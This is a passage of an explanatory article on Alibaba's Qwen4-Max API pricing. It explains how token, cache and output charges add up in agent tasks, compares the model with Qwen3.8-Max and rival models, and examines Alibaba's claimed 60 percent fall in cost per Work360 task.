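# Qwen4-Max API pricing and the 60 percent fall in cost per task on Work360

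## How the bill for an AI task is calculated

Qwen4-Max is a large language model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba made it generally available on 16 November 2026 through QwenCloud, its service for using Qwen models over an API (a connection that lets one program call another). Alibaba charges less for Qwen4-Max than for its predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max. The company also said that the average cost of a task on Work360, its own test of professional work, had fallen by about 60 percent. The amounts in TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) give a fall of 58 percent.

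Alibaba's API charges by the token, at different prices for different kinds of token, so the cost of a task depends on how many tokens of each kind it uses. A cut in token prices is therefore not the same as a fall in the cost per task.

### Tokens and their prices

Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Providers bill by the token and quote their prices per million. Input tokens are everything the customer's software sends to the model, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Output tokens are those the model generates, and they cost more. The list price is the published price before discounts or subscription terms, and news reports often give only part of it. For example, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) gives a price of $1.50 per million input tokens. Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* lists Qwen4-Max's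 output tokens at three times the price of its input tokens.

Customers also pay for output they may never read. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and Alibaba Cloud labels its output price "Chain of thought + answer", so the reasoning costs as much per token as the reply. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), which breaks down the cost of reasoning models on a range of benchmarks, found that reasoning took a median 94.7 percent of the spending on generated text. The share also depends on the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts or answers. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the share rose from 76.7 percent at high effort to 85.5 percent at xhigh, the next setting up.

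A model's effort setting alone can change the bill severalfold. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) made 2,700 runs of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on five programming tasks. Under the same price list, the typical run cost about 12 cents at low effort and 56 cents at maximum effort.

The remaining price applies to cached input, which is input the provider has already processed and stored. If a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its stored work and pass on part of the saving. Alibaba Cloud's *Context Cache* describes two modes. The implicit cache works automatically at no extra charge, and customers cannot switch it off, but Alibaba does not guarantee that repeated text will count as a hit. The explicit cache requires the customer to mark what to store. Writing text to this cache usually costs 125 percent of the input price, and each later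 hit usually costs 10 percent of it. The stored text expires after five minutes, but each hit restarts the clock. Qwen4-Max has its own cache prices, which differ from these ratios.

At the usual ratios, writing a passage to the cache and reading it once costs 135 percent of its input price, while sending it twice without a cache costs 200 percent. Alibaba Cloud's *Explicit Cache Best Practices* therefore puts the break-even point at one cache hit.

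A request can reuse cached text only where the two match without a break from the start. In Alibaba Cloud's example, if the cache holds "ABCD", the request "ABE" may reuse "AB", but the request "BCD" reuses nothing. Listing the same tools in a different order can break the match, and so can rewriting the conversation history, which agent software often does when it compresses a long conversation.

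Put together, the bill for a task is:

**cost = fresh input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price + any charges for cache writes and tools**

Fresh input is input that did not come from the cache. Text written to an explicit cache is billed at the write price instead of the ordinary input price, so the last term should include only the surcharge. Tool charges apply when a provider bills separately for a service such as web search.

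*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), a benchmark of research-level physics problems, calculates the cost of each run the same way. It charges cached input at the cached rate, other input at the standard rate, and both reasoning and response tokens at the output rate. When the models had tools, its output column covered only the final round, and text they had written in earlier rounds was counted as input. Published token counts made this way understate the output that a provider bills for.

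Batch discounts and request length can change the prices in the formula. Alibaba Cloud halves the input and output prices of some models for requests submitted in batches, but a request cannot get both the batch discount and the cache discount. Some Qwen models also cost more per token when a request is long. For example, the input price of Qwen3.7-Plus triples once a request passes 256,000 tokens, and the higher price applies to the whole request. Qwen4-Max's prices per token stay the same for requests of up to a million tokens.

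### Why an agent task is mostly input

The formula's cached term makes little difference for a single question and answer, but it matters for agent tasks, in which the model works over many steps, calling tools and reading their results. For example, it might open a file, read it, run a test, read the error and edit the file. The model keeps no memory between calls, so at every step the software resends the original instructions, everything the model has written and every tool result, with the latest exchange added at the end.

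Suppose a task takes 40 steps, and the first request contains 10,000 tokens of instructions and documents. In each step, the model generates 1,000 tokens of output and the tools return 2,000, which adds 3,000 tokens to the record. Suppose also that the cache works perfectly, so only text the model has not yet received counts as fresh.

| Step | Input sent | Of which cached | Of which fresh | Output |
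|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 13,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 16,000 | 13,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 67,000 | 64,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 127,000 | 124,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| **All 40 steps** | **2,740,000** | **2,613,000** | **127,000** | **40,000** |

The total input has two parts. The opening 10,000 tokens are sent 40 times, which makes 400,000. Each step also resends the 3,000-token additions from all earlier steps, so the first step sends none, the second sends one, and the last sends 39. That makes 3,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 39) = 3,000 × 780 = 2,340,000. The task therefore uses 2.74 million tokens of input and 40,000 of output, a ratio of more than 68 to one. Nearly all the input is repetition, since the record never held more than 130,000 tokens. For example, the 1,000 tokens the model writes at step 1 appear on the bill once as output,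 once as fresh input at step 2, and then 38 more times as cached input.

In general, a task of *n* steps that starts with *S* tokens and adds *a* at each step sends *nS* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens of input. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, and in a long task it is much larger than the first. Doubling the example to 80 steps would raise its input from 2.74 million to 10.28 million tokens, nearly four times as much. Output would only double, and fresh input would roughly double, to 247,000 tokens, so with a working cache almost all of the added input would be cached.

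Real agents do not add the same amount at every step, but their input still grows roughly as the formula above predicts. According to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*, Qwen3.8-Max took 64 steps per task on a test of work-related jobs, up from 14 for its predecessor, Qwen3.7-Max. That is 4.6 times as many steps, but input rose 15-fold because the test resends the full history each time. With the example's 10,000 and 3,000 tokens, the formula gives a 16-fold rise for the same change in steps.

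Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, compared the token use of agents and chatbots. They ran eight models on 500 real programming problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, four times each, with software that carried the full history forward unchanged. On average, working on a problem used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and most of the difference was input. They call the growth of input exponential, which overstates it. When each step adds a steady amount to the history, total input grows quadratically, which is much slower than exponential growth but still fast enough to explain a large bill.

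### Same list price, different bills

The 40-step example uses more than 20 cached tokens for every fresh one. Cutting the cached price by one cent per million tokens saves 2.6 cents on the task, while the same cut to the advertised input price saves about an eighth of a cent. Once the cached price exceeds about 5 percent of the fresh price, the task's cached input costs more in total than its fresh input. At the 20 percent that Alibaba usually charges for implicit hits, the cached input would cost four times as much as the fresh input.

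Across the 2,700 runs Smékal measured, output was only 2.7 percent of the tokens but 51.1 percent of the spending. Cached input was 96.3 percent of all input and accounted for about 35 percent of the spending. Fresh input, which is billed at the advertised input price, accounted for the other 13.4 percent, so that price had less effect on the bill than the price of output or cached input.

Bai and colleagues found that input dominates the cost of agents even with caching, whereas in Smékal's runs output cost slightly more than input. The two results are compatible because, as Smékal points out, the split depends on the price schedule and on how often the cache hits. The split for Qwen4-Max therefore has to be calculated from its own prices and token counts. For Qwen4-Max too, the share of tokens that are input or output is a poor guide to their share of the bill.

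The bill also depends on whether the cache works. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested prompt caching in 500 agent sessions on four flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that it cut API costs by between 41 and 80 percent. A customer whose software keeps changing the start of the request loses that saving. Even one miss late in a task is expensive. If the cache failed completely at step 40 of the example, all 127,000 tokens of that request would count as fresh, and the fresh input for the whole task would almost double. With an explicit cache, a tool that takes more than five minutes to return its result could cause such a miss.

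The bill also depends on how the model works through the task. A second model with the same prices might finish the example task in 20 steps, adding the same 3,000 tokens at each. It would send 770,000 tokens of input, 28 percent of the first model's total, and generate half the output. Differences on this scale occur in practice. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same problems. The gap remained on the 230 problems that all eight models solved, so harder problems do not explain it. The models that used fewer tokens opened and edited fewer files. In those that used more, about half of these actions returned to a file the model had already handled, and each repeat lengthened the record that every later step had to include.

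A buyer who ranks models by list price will therefore often get the order wrong. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a study of 336 comparisons between models on particular tasks, in which the model with the lower list prices cost more about a third of the time. For long agent tasks, the number of steps and the cached price are the first things to check. *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线* (杨, 2026) reported that Alibaba made an especially large cut to the cached price in November.

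## Before November 2026: cheap tokens and expensive tasks

Alibaba measured the 60 percent fall against Qwen3.8-Max, which it had released in early August 2026. That model had lower list prices than the previous flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, but in outside tests its average task cost about twice as much because it used many more tokens. Qwen4-Max therefore had plenty of room to reduce the cost per task.

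### Prices up to August

In January, Alibaba's flagship model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, cost more per token for long requests. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, recorded prices of $1.20 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for requests with up to 32,000 input tokens, and $3 and $15 for those with more than 128,000. Qwen3.7-Max followed in May with a single price for requests of any length up to a million tokens, which made short requests more expensive and the longest ones cheaper.

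*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* give the prices of the next two full releases. A July preview of Qwen3.8-Max still had the old input and output prices, so the 20 percent cut came only in August.

| Model | Month (2026) | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | May | $2.50 | $0.25 | $7.50 |
| Qwen3.8-Max preview | July | $2.50 | – | $7.50 |
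| Qwen3.8-Max | August | $2.00 | $0.25 | $6.00 |

Sources disagree about the cached price of Qwen3.7-Max. The Decoder puts it at $0.50 and another article at $0.25. If The Decoder's figure is right, Alibaba halved the price in August. But the two articles were probably quoting different cache modes, since Alibaba usually charges 10 percent of the input price for explicit cache hits and 20 percent for implicit hits. With an input price of $2.50, those rates come to $0.25 and $0.50.

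The difference matters for agent tasks. At the prices in the table, the 40-step task described earlier would have cost $1.27 on Qwen3.7-Max and $1.15 on Qwen3.8-Max, about 10 percent less. If the customer had been paying $0.50 for cached input, the cost would have fallen by 40 percent, from $1.92 to $1.15. Both calculations assume the two models used the same number of tokens, which they did not. They also leave out the charge for writing to an explicit cache. LLM Gateway's *Qwen3.8 Max*, a reseller's listing, gives that charge as $2.50 per million tokens for the August model and lists a separate charge of one cent per web search.

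The August cut may not have reached every customer. The $2 and $6 prices are from Alibaba Cloud's Singapore list (Nordqvist, 2026, *Alibaba updates Qwen3.8 Max as Chinese AI rivals target workplace tools*). King of Computer Media's *Major upgrade through post-training alone!* (2026) gives lower prices for most other regions, $1.65 for input and $4.951 for output. At about 7.27 yuan to the dollar, those are 12 and 36 yuan, the same as Alibaba Cloud's list prices for Qwen3.7-Max. Customers who paid the yuan prices therefore seem to have had no cut in input or output prices in August.

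### The June discount

The steepest reduction before November was a promotion on Qoder, Alibaba's platform for coding with AI agents. On 23 June, Alibaba announced that international users would pay 80 percent less for Qwen3.7-Max between 10pm and 8am Beijing time (Shen, 2026, *Alibaba slashes Qwen AI model price during US working hours*). The smaller Qwen3.7-Plus was 60 percent cheaper in the same hours. The offer applied every day, and Shen gives no end date. It came days after a separate half-price offer on Qwen3.7-Max ended.

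Alibaba's "off-peak" discount applied from 10am to 8pm on the US East Coast and from 7am to 5pm on the West Coast. In its post, the company told users in the Americas that the discount covered most of their workday. In China the discount applied to a related tool, Qoderwork, and Alibaba suggested that users there queue jobs before going to bed.

The discount did not change the API's list price. In a September comparison that excluded promotions, Nordqvist found Qwen3.8-Max priced 20 percent below the list price of Qwen3.7-Max. In June, a developer calling the API from other software would have paid the full rate, while a Qoder user would have paid a fifth of the platform's usual price during the discount hours. That Qoder user could have paid more after moving to Qwen3.8-Max in August.

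### What outside testers found in August

Artificial Analysis tested Qwen3.8-Max when it came out, using GDPval-AA, the firm's test of work-related tasks. On that test, steps per task rose from 14 to 64 and input rose 15-fold.

The additional steps produced better work. GDPval-AA ranks models by Elo ratings from head-to-head comparisons of their results. The Decoder reported that Qwen3.8-Max reached 1,739, which was 468 points above its predecessor. Under the standard Elo formula, a model with that lead would win about 94 percent of comparisons. Qwen3.8-Max was also 54 points ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which corresponds to winning about 58 percent.

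Its position was weaker on the Intelligence Index, the composite benchmark for which Artificial Analysis also publishes an average cost per task. By The Decoder's figures, the model cost $1.14 per task, up from $0.53 for Qwen3.7-Max, even though every token price had fallen by at least 20 percent. At the old prices, the same work would have cost at least $1.43, so the model's price-weighted token use had grown at least 2.7-fold. Kimi K3 scored one point higher and cost $0.86 per task, about 25 percent less.

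*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, published later in August, has slightly different figures and a wider set of rivals:

| Model | Intelligence Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60 | $0.86 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | $1.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57 | $2.03 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 57 | $0.40 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 47 | $0.54 |

Qwen3.8-Max was thus good value next to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and poor value next to Kimi K3. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored within a point of Qwen3.8-Max for little more than a third of the cost. Effort settings account for some of these differences. The three rivals ran at "max" or "xhigh", and Qwen3.8-Max defaults to "xhigh", its highest setting.

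The two articles also give different scores for Qwen3.8-Max, 56 in The Decoder and 58 in the later one. Artificial Analysis most likely revised the index in between, because other models' scores rose too. Kimi K3 went from 57 to 60, and Qwen3.7-Max from 46 to 47. Artificial Analysis' page *Qwen3.8 Max vs. GPT-5.1 (high)* gives 53, probably from yet another version of the index.

Changes to the index can move a model's score by much more than two points. Qwen3.7-Max scored 56.6 at its launch, when the index combined ten tests, and 46 or 47 in August, when it combined nine. Comparing that launch score with The Decoder's 56 for Qwen3.8-Max would wrongly suggest that Alibaba had made no progress in between. The costs differed by no more than a cent between the two August articles, so the finding that a task on Qwen3.8-Max cost about twice as much does not depend on which score is right.

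Some results got worse despite the higher cost. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, Qwen3.8-Max scored 10 points lower than its predecessor. It gave about as many correct answers, but its hallucination rate rose from 23 to 40 percent because it more often guessed instead of declining to answer. Buyers who mainly needed answers to factual questions had little reason to pay for the upgrade.

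The high costs also appeared outside long agent tasks. TrueFoundry, a company that sells software for managing AI models, gave ten tasks to three models and repeated the test three times. Qwen3.8-Max solved all of them, at 1.4 to 2.8 cents per solved task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 0.7 cents and Kimi K3 about 0.8 to 1.0 cents, although Kimi K3 failed one task in one of its runs. Qwen3.8-Max was therefore two to four times as expensive per solved task as GPT-5.6 Sol, even though GPT-5.6 Sol's tokens cost about five times as much. TrueFoundry attributes this to Qwen3.8-Max writing far more on the harder problems. Ten tasks are too few to rank the models, but the result agrees with Artificial Analysis's finding on a much larger set.

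List prices did not reflect this. Artificial Analysis also publishes a blended price, based on a mix of 70 percent cached input tokens, 20 percent fresh input and 10 percent output. Qwen3.8-Max's blended price was $1.18 per million tokens, less than the $1.34 for OpenAI's older GPT-5.1. But a blended price does not account for the number of tokens a model uses per task, which is what made Qwen3.8-Max expensive.

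### The September snapshot and the November comparison

On 2 September, Alibaba released qwen3.8-max-0902, an updated snapshot of Qwen3.8-Max. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model with its release date in its name. According to TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026), Alibaba had trained the model further for coding and for office work done alongside a user. The underlying model and the prices did not change. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and uses 95 billion of them for each token.

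The update raised the model's front-end web development score on Code Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, by 22 points to 1,691. That put it first, though only 3 points ahead of Claude Opus 5. The ranking covers the quality of the results and not their cost.

Alibaba could therefore have used either of two versions of Qwen3.8-Max as its baseline in November, and the available accounts do not settle which. PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of Alibaba's announcement, and 杨 both call the baseline Qwen3.8-Max, which could mean either version. King of Computer Media noted in September that Alibaba's documentation still offered the new snapshot as plain "qwen3.8-max". If Alibaba's testers used that name in November, they may well have been running the September version.

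Alibaba seems to have calculated the baseline cost per Work360 task by applying its yuan and Singapore price lists to the same token counts. PyTorchKR gives the cost as $4.43 and 杨 gives it as 26.58 yuan, which is exactly six times as much. The model's yuan prices (12 and 36) are also six times its Singapore prices ($2 and $6), but the market exchange rate was not six yuan to the dollar. Both versions had the same prices, so the cost doesn't show which version produced the tokens.

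The choice of version affects only the part of the 60 percent that comes from using fewer tokens. If the snapshot already used fewer tokens than the August model, and Alibaba compared Qwen4-Max with the August model, customers had been getting some of the reported saving since September. The snapshot could equally have used more, because Alibaba trained it for longer and more complex jobs. The published costs per task can't be compared to find out, because Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* gives $10.03 for the snapshot on a later version of the index than the one used for the $1.13 in August.

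### Running Qwen3.8-Max without Alibaba's API

Customers could use Qwen3.8-Max without paying Alibaba's prices, because anyone with suitable hardware could download the model's weights (its parameters) and run it themselves. Alibaba (2026) promised to publish the weights in its launch statement of 3 August. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, which uses the name of the downloadable version, dates the release to 12 August. Alibaba had not published the weights of a Max model before.

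The licence is Alibaba's own. It resembles the MIT licence, a short and permissive one common in open-source software, but adds conditions for large companies:

- A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model.
- A company that sells access to the model, or a coding assistant built on it, needs a separate licence from Alibaba once its revenue passes $50 million a year.

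Forkast adds that the licence has no explicit geographic restrictions. A business can therefore use the model for its own internal work without paying Alibaba.

The downloadable version is a reduced version of the API model. According to Qwen's model card, it handles only text, while the API version also accepts images and can use tools that Alibaba provides. Its default context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) is 262,144 tokens, which the operator can extend, compared with a default of a million on the API. The operator cannot switch off its reasoning but can lower the effort from xhigh to medium or low. The download also lacks the September update, since Artificial Analysis lists the weights of that snapshot as unavailable.

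Hardware is a bigger obstacle than the licence for most buyers. At one byte per parameter, the weights need 2.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 30 processors with 80 gigabytes each before the model processed any text. A company that rents such a cluster pays by the hour, so it saves money only if it keeps the machines busy. The practical alternative is to buy from another provider. Artificial Analysis counted four that offered the model through an API, and competition among them could push the price below Alibaba's $2 for input and $6 for output. The median for large open-weight models was already lower, at $0.53 for input and $2.10 for output.

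A cheaper host lowers the price of each token but does not reduce the 64 steps or the long reasoning. To avoid those costs, a buyer could use another Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-27B. It has 27 billion parameters and came out in the same month under the standard Apache 2.0 licence, without the conditions attached to the larger model. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that Alibaba says a compressed version can run on a laptop. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the Intelligence Index in August, five points more than Qwen3.7-Max, which had been Alibaba's flagship until that month.

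## The November 2026 price list

Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November 2026 and made the model generally available on 16 November, according to TechNode. During the preview, customers could use it only through the Token Plan, an Alibaba subscription that measures usage in credits instead of billing per token. Per-token pricing began with the general release. TrustList's *Qwen4-Max launch* (2026) dates the release to 15 November, probably because of time zones. EconoTimes' *Qwen4-Max Pricing in Singapore Undercuts Qwen3.8-Max by 25%* (2026) appeared at 02:45 UTC on 16 November, when it was the evening of the 15th in the United States.

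TrustList expected the preview to close on 25 November. On 27 November, Kowalski (2026) reported in *Alibaba retires Qwen4-Max-Preview and switches the old ID to standard pricing* that Alibaba still accepted requests under the preview's old name but now deducted credits for them at the standard Qwen4-Max rate. Software that used the old name kept working, so its users had to compare their credits per task before and after the switch to see whether they were paying more.

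### International prices

The new international list cut input and output prices by 25 percent and cached input prices by up to 70 percent.

| Charge per million tokens | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $2.00 | $1.50 | −25% |
| Output | $6.00 | $4.50 | −25% |
| Cached input, implicit cache | $0.25 | $0.075 | −70% |
| Cached input, explicit cache | $0.17 | $0.075 | −56% |
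| Cache write, five minutes | $2.50 | $1.875 | −25% |
| Cache write, one hour | – | $3.00 | – |

The Qwen4-Max prices come from TrustList, which took them from Alibaba Cloud's pages. The price tracker ModelIndex.ai lists the same figures, with the five-minute write charge rounded to $1.88. The cache prices for Qwen3.8-Max come from CometAPI, a reseller.

Schock (2026) reports in *Qwen4-Max: Alibabas KI-Modell billiger, doch nicht an der Spitze* that the cached price fell by 70 percent, which is the fall from the old implicit price of $0.25. Customers who used the explicit cache were already paying $0.17, so their price fell by 56 percent. Both rows of the table assume that $0.075 applies to both modes, because the published listings give only one cached price for Qwen4-Max. Alibaba Cloud shows the model's exact cache prices only in its customer console.

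Alibaba Cloud's general documentation describes only a five-minute explicit cache, so the one-hour option appears to be new with Qwen4-Max. Writing text to the one-hour cache costs $1.50 per million tokens more than sending it as ordinary input, and each later hit saves $1.425 per million. It therefore takes two hits to recover the extra cost, compared with one for the five-minute cache.

Qwen3.8-Max costs the same as before on Alibaba Cloud's November list, so customers have to switch to Qwen4-Max to get the lower prices. Alibaba removed Qwen3-Max from the list at some point after September. It had cost 2.5 yuan per million input tokens for short requests in Beijing, a quarter of the price of Qwen4-Max.

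### Prices in China and other regions

Customers in China got a smaller cut. Alibaba Cloud's price list for its Chinese site quotes every region in yuan and has two price levels for Qwen4-Max:

| Region and deployment scope | Qwen3.8-Max, input / output | Qwen4-Max, input / output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, and "Global" scope elsewhere | 12 / 36 yuan | 10 / 30 yuan | −17% |
| Singapore, and US-only scope in Virginia | 14.988 / 44.965 yuan | 10.938 / 32.813 yuan | −27% |

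The deployment scope determines where Alibaba may process a request. A customer in Virginia can choose the "Global" scope at the Beijing price, or pay more to keep the processing in the United States. This restriction adds 9 percent to the price of Qwen4-Max, down from 25 percent for Qwen3.8-Max.

The Singapore price fell by 27 percent in yuan but by 25 percent in dollars because the two yuan prices use different exchange rates. The old price of $2.00 appears as 14.988 yuan (7.49 yuan to the dollar), and the new price of $1.50 appears as 10.938 yuan (7.29 to the dollar). Neither was the market rate. *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%* (一水, 2026) converts $1.50 to about 10.1 yuan, implying a rate of about 6.7. At that rate, a customer who pays in dollars pays almost the same as a customer in Beijing.

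Beijing's input and output prices did not change in August, so the 17 percent cut was the first there since Qwen3.7-Max came out in May. Over the same period, the international input price fell by 40 percent, from $2.50 to $1.50. The yuan list does not include cached prices. If cached input in Beijing costs 5 percent of the input price, as it does on the international list, it costs 0.5 yuan.

### The 40-step task at the old and new prices

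How much a customer saves on a whole task depends on how well the cache works. The 40-step task described earlier sends 2.74 million tokens of input, of which 2.613 million repeat earlier text, and generates 40,000 tokens of output. At international prices, with the implicit cache, it costs:

| Repeated input found in the cache | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.72 | $4.29 | 25% |
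| 50% | $3.43 | $2.43 | 29% |
| 80% | $2.06 | $1.31 | 36% |
| 90% | $1.60 | $0.94 | 41% |
| All | $1.15 | $0.57 | 51% |

With a perfect cache, the task costs 19 cents for fresh input, 20 cents for cached input and 18 cents for output on Qwen4-Max. On Qwen3.8-Max, the same tokens cost 25, 65 and 24 cents. Cached input fell from more than half of the bill to about a third, and its lower cost accounts for 46 of the 58 cents saved.

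The saving rises steeply only when nearly all the repeated text is found in the cache. A customer whose software finds 80 percent of it there saves 36 percent, closer to the 25 percent cut in the input price than to 51 percent. A single question with no repeated text costs 25 percent less, as in the top row.

Well-built software can realistically have nearly all of its input cached. The cached share in Smékal's runs was slightly higher than the 95.4 percent in the bottom row of the table, though those runs used Kimi K3, not an Alibaba model.

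Cache misses also matter more than they did. Fresh input used to cost 8 times as much as cached input and now costs 20 times as much. If the cache misses a tenth of the repeated text, the task's cost rises by 66 percent on Qwen4-Max, compared with 40 percent on Qwen3.8-Max. Qwen4-Max is still cheaper at every hit rate, but customers who move to it have more to gain from fixing software that breaks the cache.

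The explicit cache adds write charges. If the agent writes all 127,000 fresh tokens to the five-minute cache, the task costs $1.00 on Qwen3.8-Max and $0.61 on Qwen4-Max, a saving of 39 percent. On Qwen3.8-Max, the explicit cache is cheaper than the implicit one even when both work perfectly, because its hits cost less. On Qwen4-Max, it costs about 5 cents more per task, so the only reason to use it is reliability.

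With the one-hour cache, the task costs $0.76, 14 cents more than with the five-minute cache. The extra can be worth paying if the agent has to wait for a slow tool or a person's approval. If the five-minute cache expires just before step 40, the agent has to write 124,000 tokens to the cache again, which adds 22 cents. A single expiry at step 26 or later adds more than 14 cents.

### Discounts and subscriptions

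Alibaba Cloud's November list shows a temporary 20 percent discount on the smaller Qwen3.7-Plus but none on Qwen4-Max, so the prices above do not seem to be an introductory offer. Customers can still pay less in several ways, though some of the terms date from before the model's release.

The half-price batch rate, if Alibaba offers it for Qwen4-Max, excludes the cache discount, so the tokens of the 40-step task would cost $2.15, almost four times the cost with a perfect cache. Caching is cheaper than batching once about 58 percent of the repeated text comes from the cache. Batches also suit agents poorly, because an agent needs the result of each request before it can send the next. They make more sense for large numbers of separate questions.

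New customers in Beijing get a million free tokens of Qwen4-Max, valid for 90 days. If cached tokens count in full, the 40-step task would use up the free million during step 23.

Larger customers can get a discount by committing to spend a set amount each month. In August, Alibaba Cloud offered these customers up to 53 percent off all models that Alibaba itself supplies. Qwen4-Max would qualify if the terms have not changed.

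The Token Plan is harder to compare with the list price. QwenCloud's *Token Plan* (2026), a sales page from before the release of Qwen4-Max, advertised it as around 40 percent cheaper than paying by the token. Alibaba Cloud's August documentation for China gives the prices of team seats:

| Monthly price | Credits per month | Price per 1,000 credits |
|---|---|---|
| 150 yuan | 25,000 | 6.00 yuan |
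| 550 yuan | 100,000 | 5.50 yuan |
| 1,398 yuan | 250,000 | 5.59 yuan |

The largest seat thus cost slightly more per credit than the middle one. These were limited-time prices. A seat's value to a Qwen4-Max user also depends on how many credits the model uses per call, so buyers cannot simply take 40 percent off $1.50 and $4.50.

Alibaba Cloud also limits the plan to interactive tools, such as the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and prohibits automated production calls on the personal edition. A company that builds Qwen4-Max into its own product therefore has to pay by the token.

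### What may lie behind the cut

Qwen4-Max probably needs less computation per token than Qwen3.8-Max. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few groups for each token. The two models have the same number of total parameters, but by Schock's figures Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion per token, down from 95 billion for Qwen3.8-Max. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses, so the computation falls by about 25 percent, from 190 billion operations per token to 142 billion.

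That matches the cut in the input and output prices, but the match may be a coincidence. The rule of thumb leaves out attention, the computation that relates each token to the earlier text. Attention takes more work as a request gets longer, and it can be a large part of the cost late in an agent task. The hardware also has to hold all 2.4 trillion parameters, no matter how few each token uses.

A more efficient form of attention might explain the larger cut in the cached price. On a cache hit, the provider does not reprocess the old text, but it still has to keep the stored results, load them and relate the new tokens to them. Sparse attention reduces that work by relating each new token to only a selected part of the earlier text. 一水 attributes the lower costs partly to a new architecture but does not describe its attention mechanism, so this explanation is a guess.

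Competition could also have contributed to the cut. Alibaba Cloud also sells other companies' models, whose cached prices are 2 percent of the input price for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 10 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 20 to 25 percent for GLM-5.3. Alibaba's flagship moved from the middle of this range to near the bottom, as its implicit cached price fell from 12.5 percent of the input price for Qwen3.8-Max to 5 percent for Qwen4-Max.

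The regional prices are better evidence that computing costs alone did not determine the cut. A more efficient model saves the same amount of computation in Beijing as in Singapore, yet the price fell 17 percent in one and 25 percent in the other. Alibaba's serving costs and profit margins are not public. The company may have passed on only part of a larger saving, or accepted a lower margin to win customers.

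Alibaba faces no direct price competition from other hosts of Qwen4-Max, because it has not released the model's weights. OpenRouter and Vercel AI Gateway resell access to the model, but ModelIndex.ai lists Alibaba as the only company running it. Customers who find the price too high cannot switch to a cheaper host, which they could do with Qwen3.8-Max.

### Rivals' list prices

In mid-November, Qwen4-Max's output tokens were much cheaper than those of four prominent rivals.

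| Model | Company | Output, per million tokens | Date of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | $4.50 | 16 November |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | $7.50 | mid-November |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | more than $9 | 17 November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | about $18 | 17 November |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | more than $45 | 17 November |

The price for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google had released days earlier, is from TrustList. The last three amounts are calculated from 一水's ratios. Qwen4-Max's output price was less than half that of Kimi K3.1 Pro, about a quarter that of Claude Opus 5.5 and less than a tenth that of GPT-6 Astra.

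Alibaba also sells cheaper models, including Qwen3.8-Flash, which costs $0.15 for input and $0.47 for output, about a tenth of the price of Qwen4-Max.

Output is only about a third of the bill for the 40-step task on Qwen4-Max with a perfect cache, so these ratios do not apply to whole tasks. The cached price matters about as much as the output price. Kimi K3.1 Pro charges 10 percent of its input price for cached tokens, compared with 5 percent for Qwen4-Max. If Kimi K3.1 Pro's input price is also higher, its cached tokens cost more than twice as much as Qwen4-Max's.

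Models also differ in how they split text into tokens and, as in TrueFoundry's August test, in how many tokens they use for a task. To match Qwen4-Max's output cost on the same task, Claude Opus 5.5 would have to use about a quarter as many output tokens, and GPT-6 Astra less than a tenth as many.

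## The Work360 test and the 60 percent figure

The average cost of a Work360 task fell because Alibaba charges less per token and because Qwen4-Max used fewer tokens than Qwen3.8-Max. None of the launch reports gives the split between the two, but an estimate from the published figures attributes more than half of the saving to lower prices.

### What Work360 covers

The Qwen team developed Work360 to simulate and classify complex professional work. It covers 26 fields, which are divided into 182 subfields and 721 specialisms, according to 杨. The cases Alibaba showed at the launch suggest the kind of work it has in mind. They include 3D modelling in Blender, planning a car production line, investment research, legal due diligence and support for doctors in critical care. 杨 does not say whether any of them is a Work360 task.

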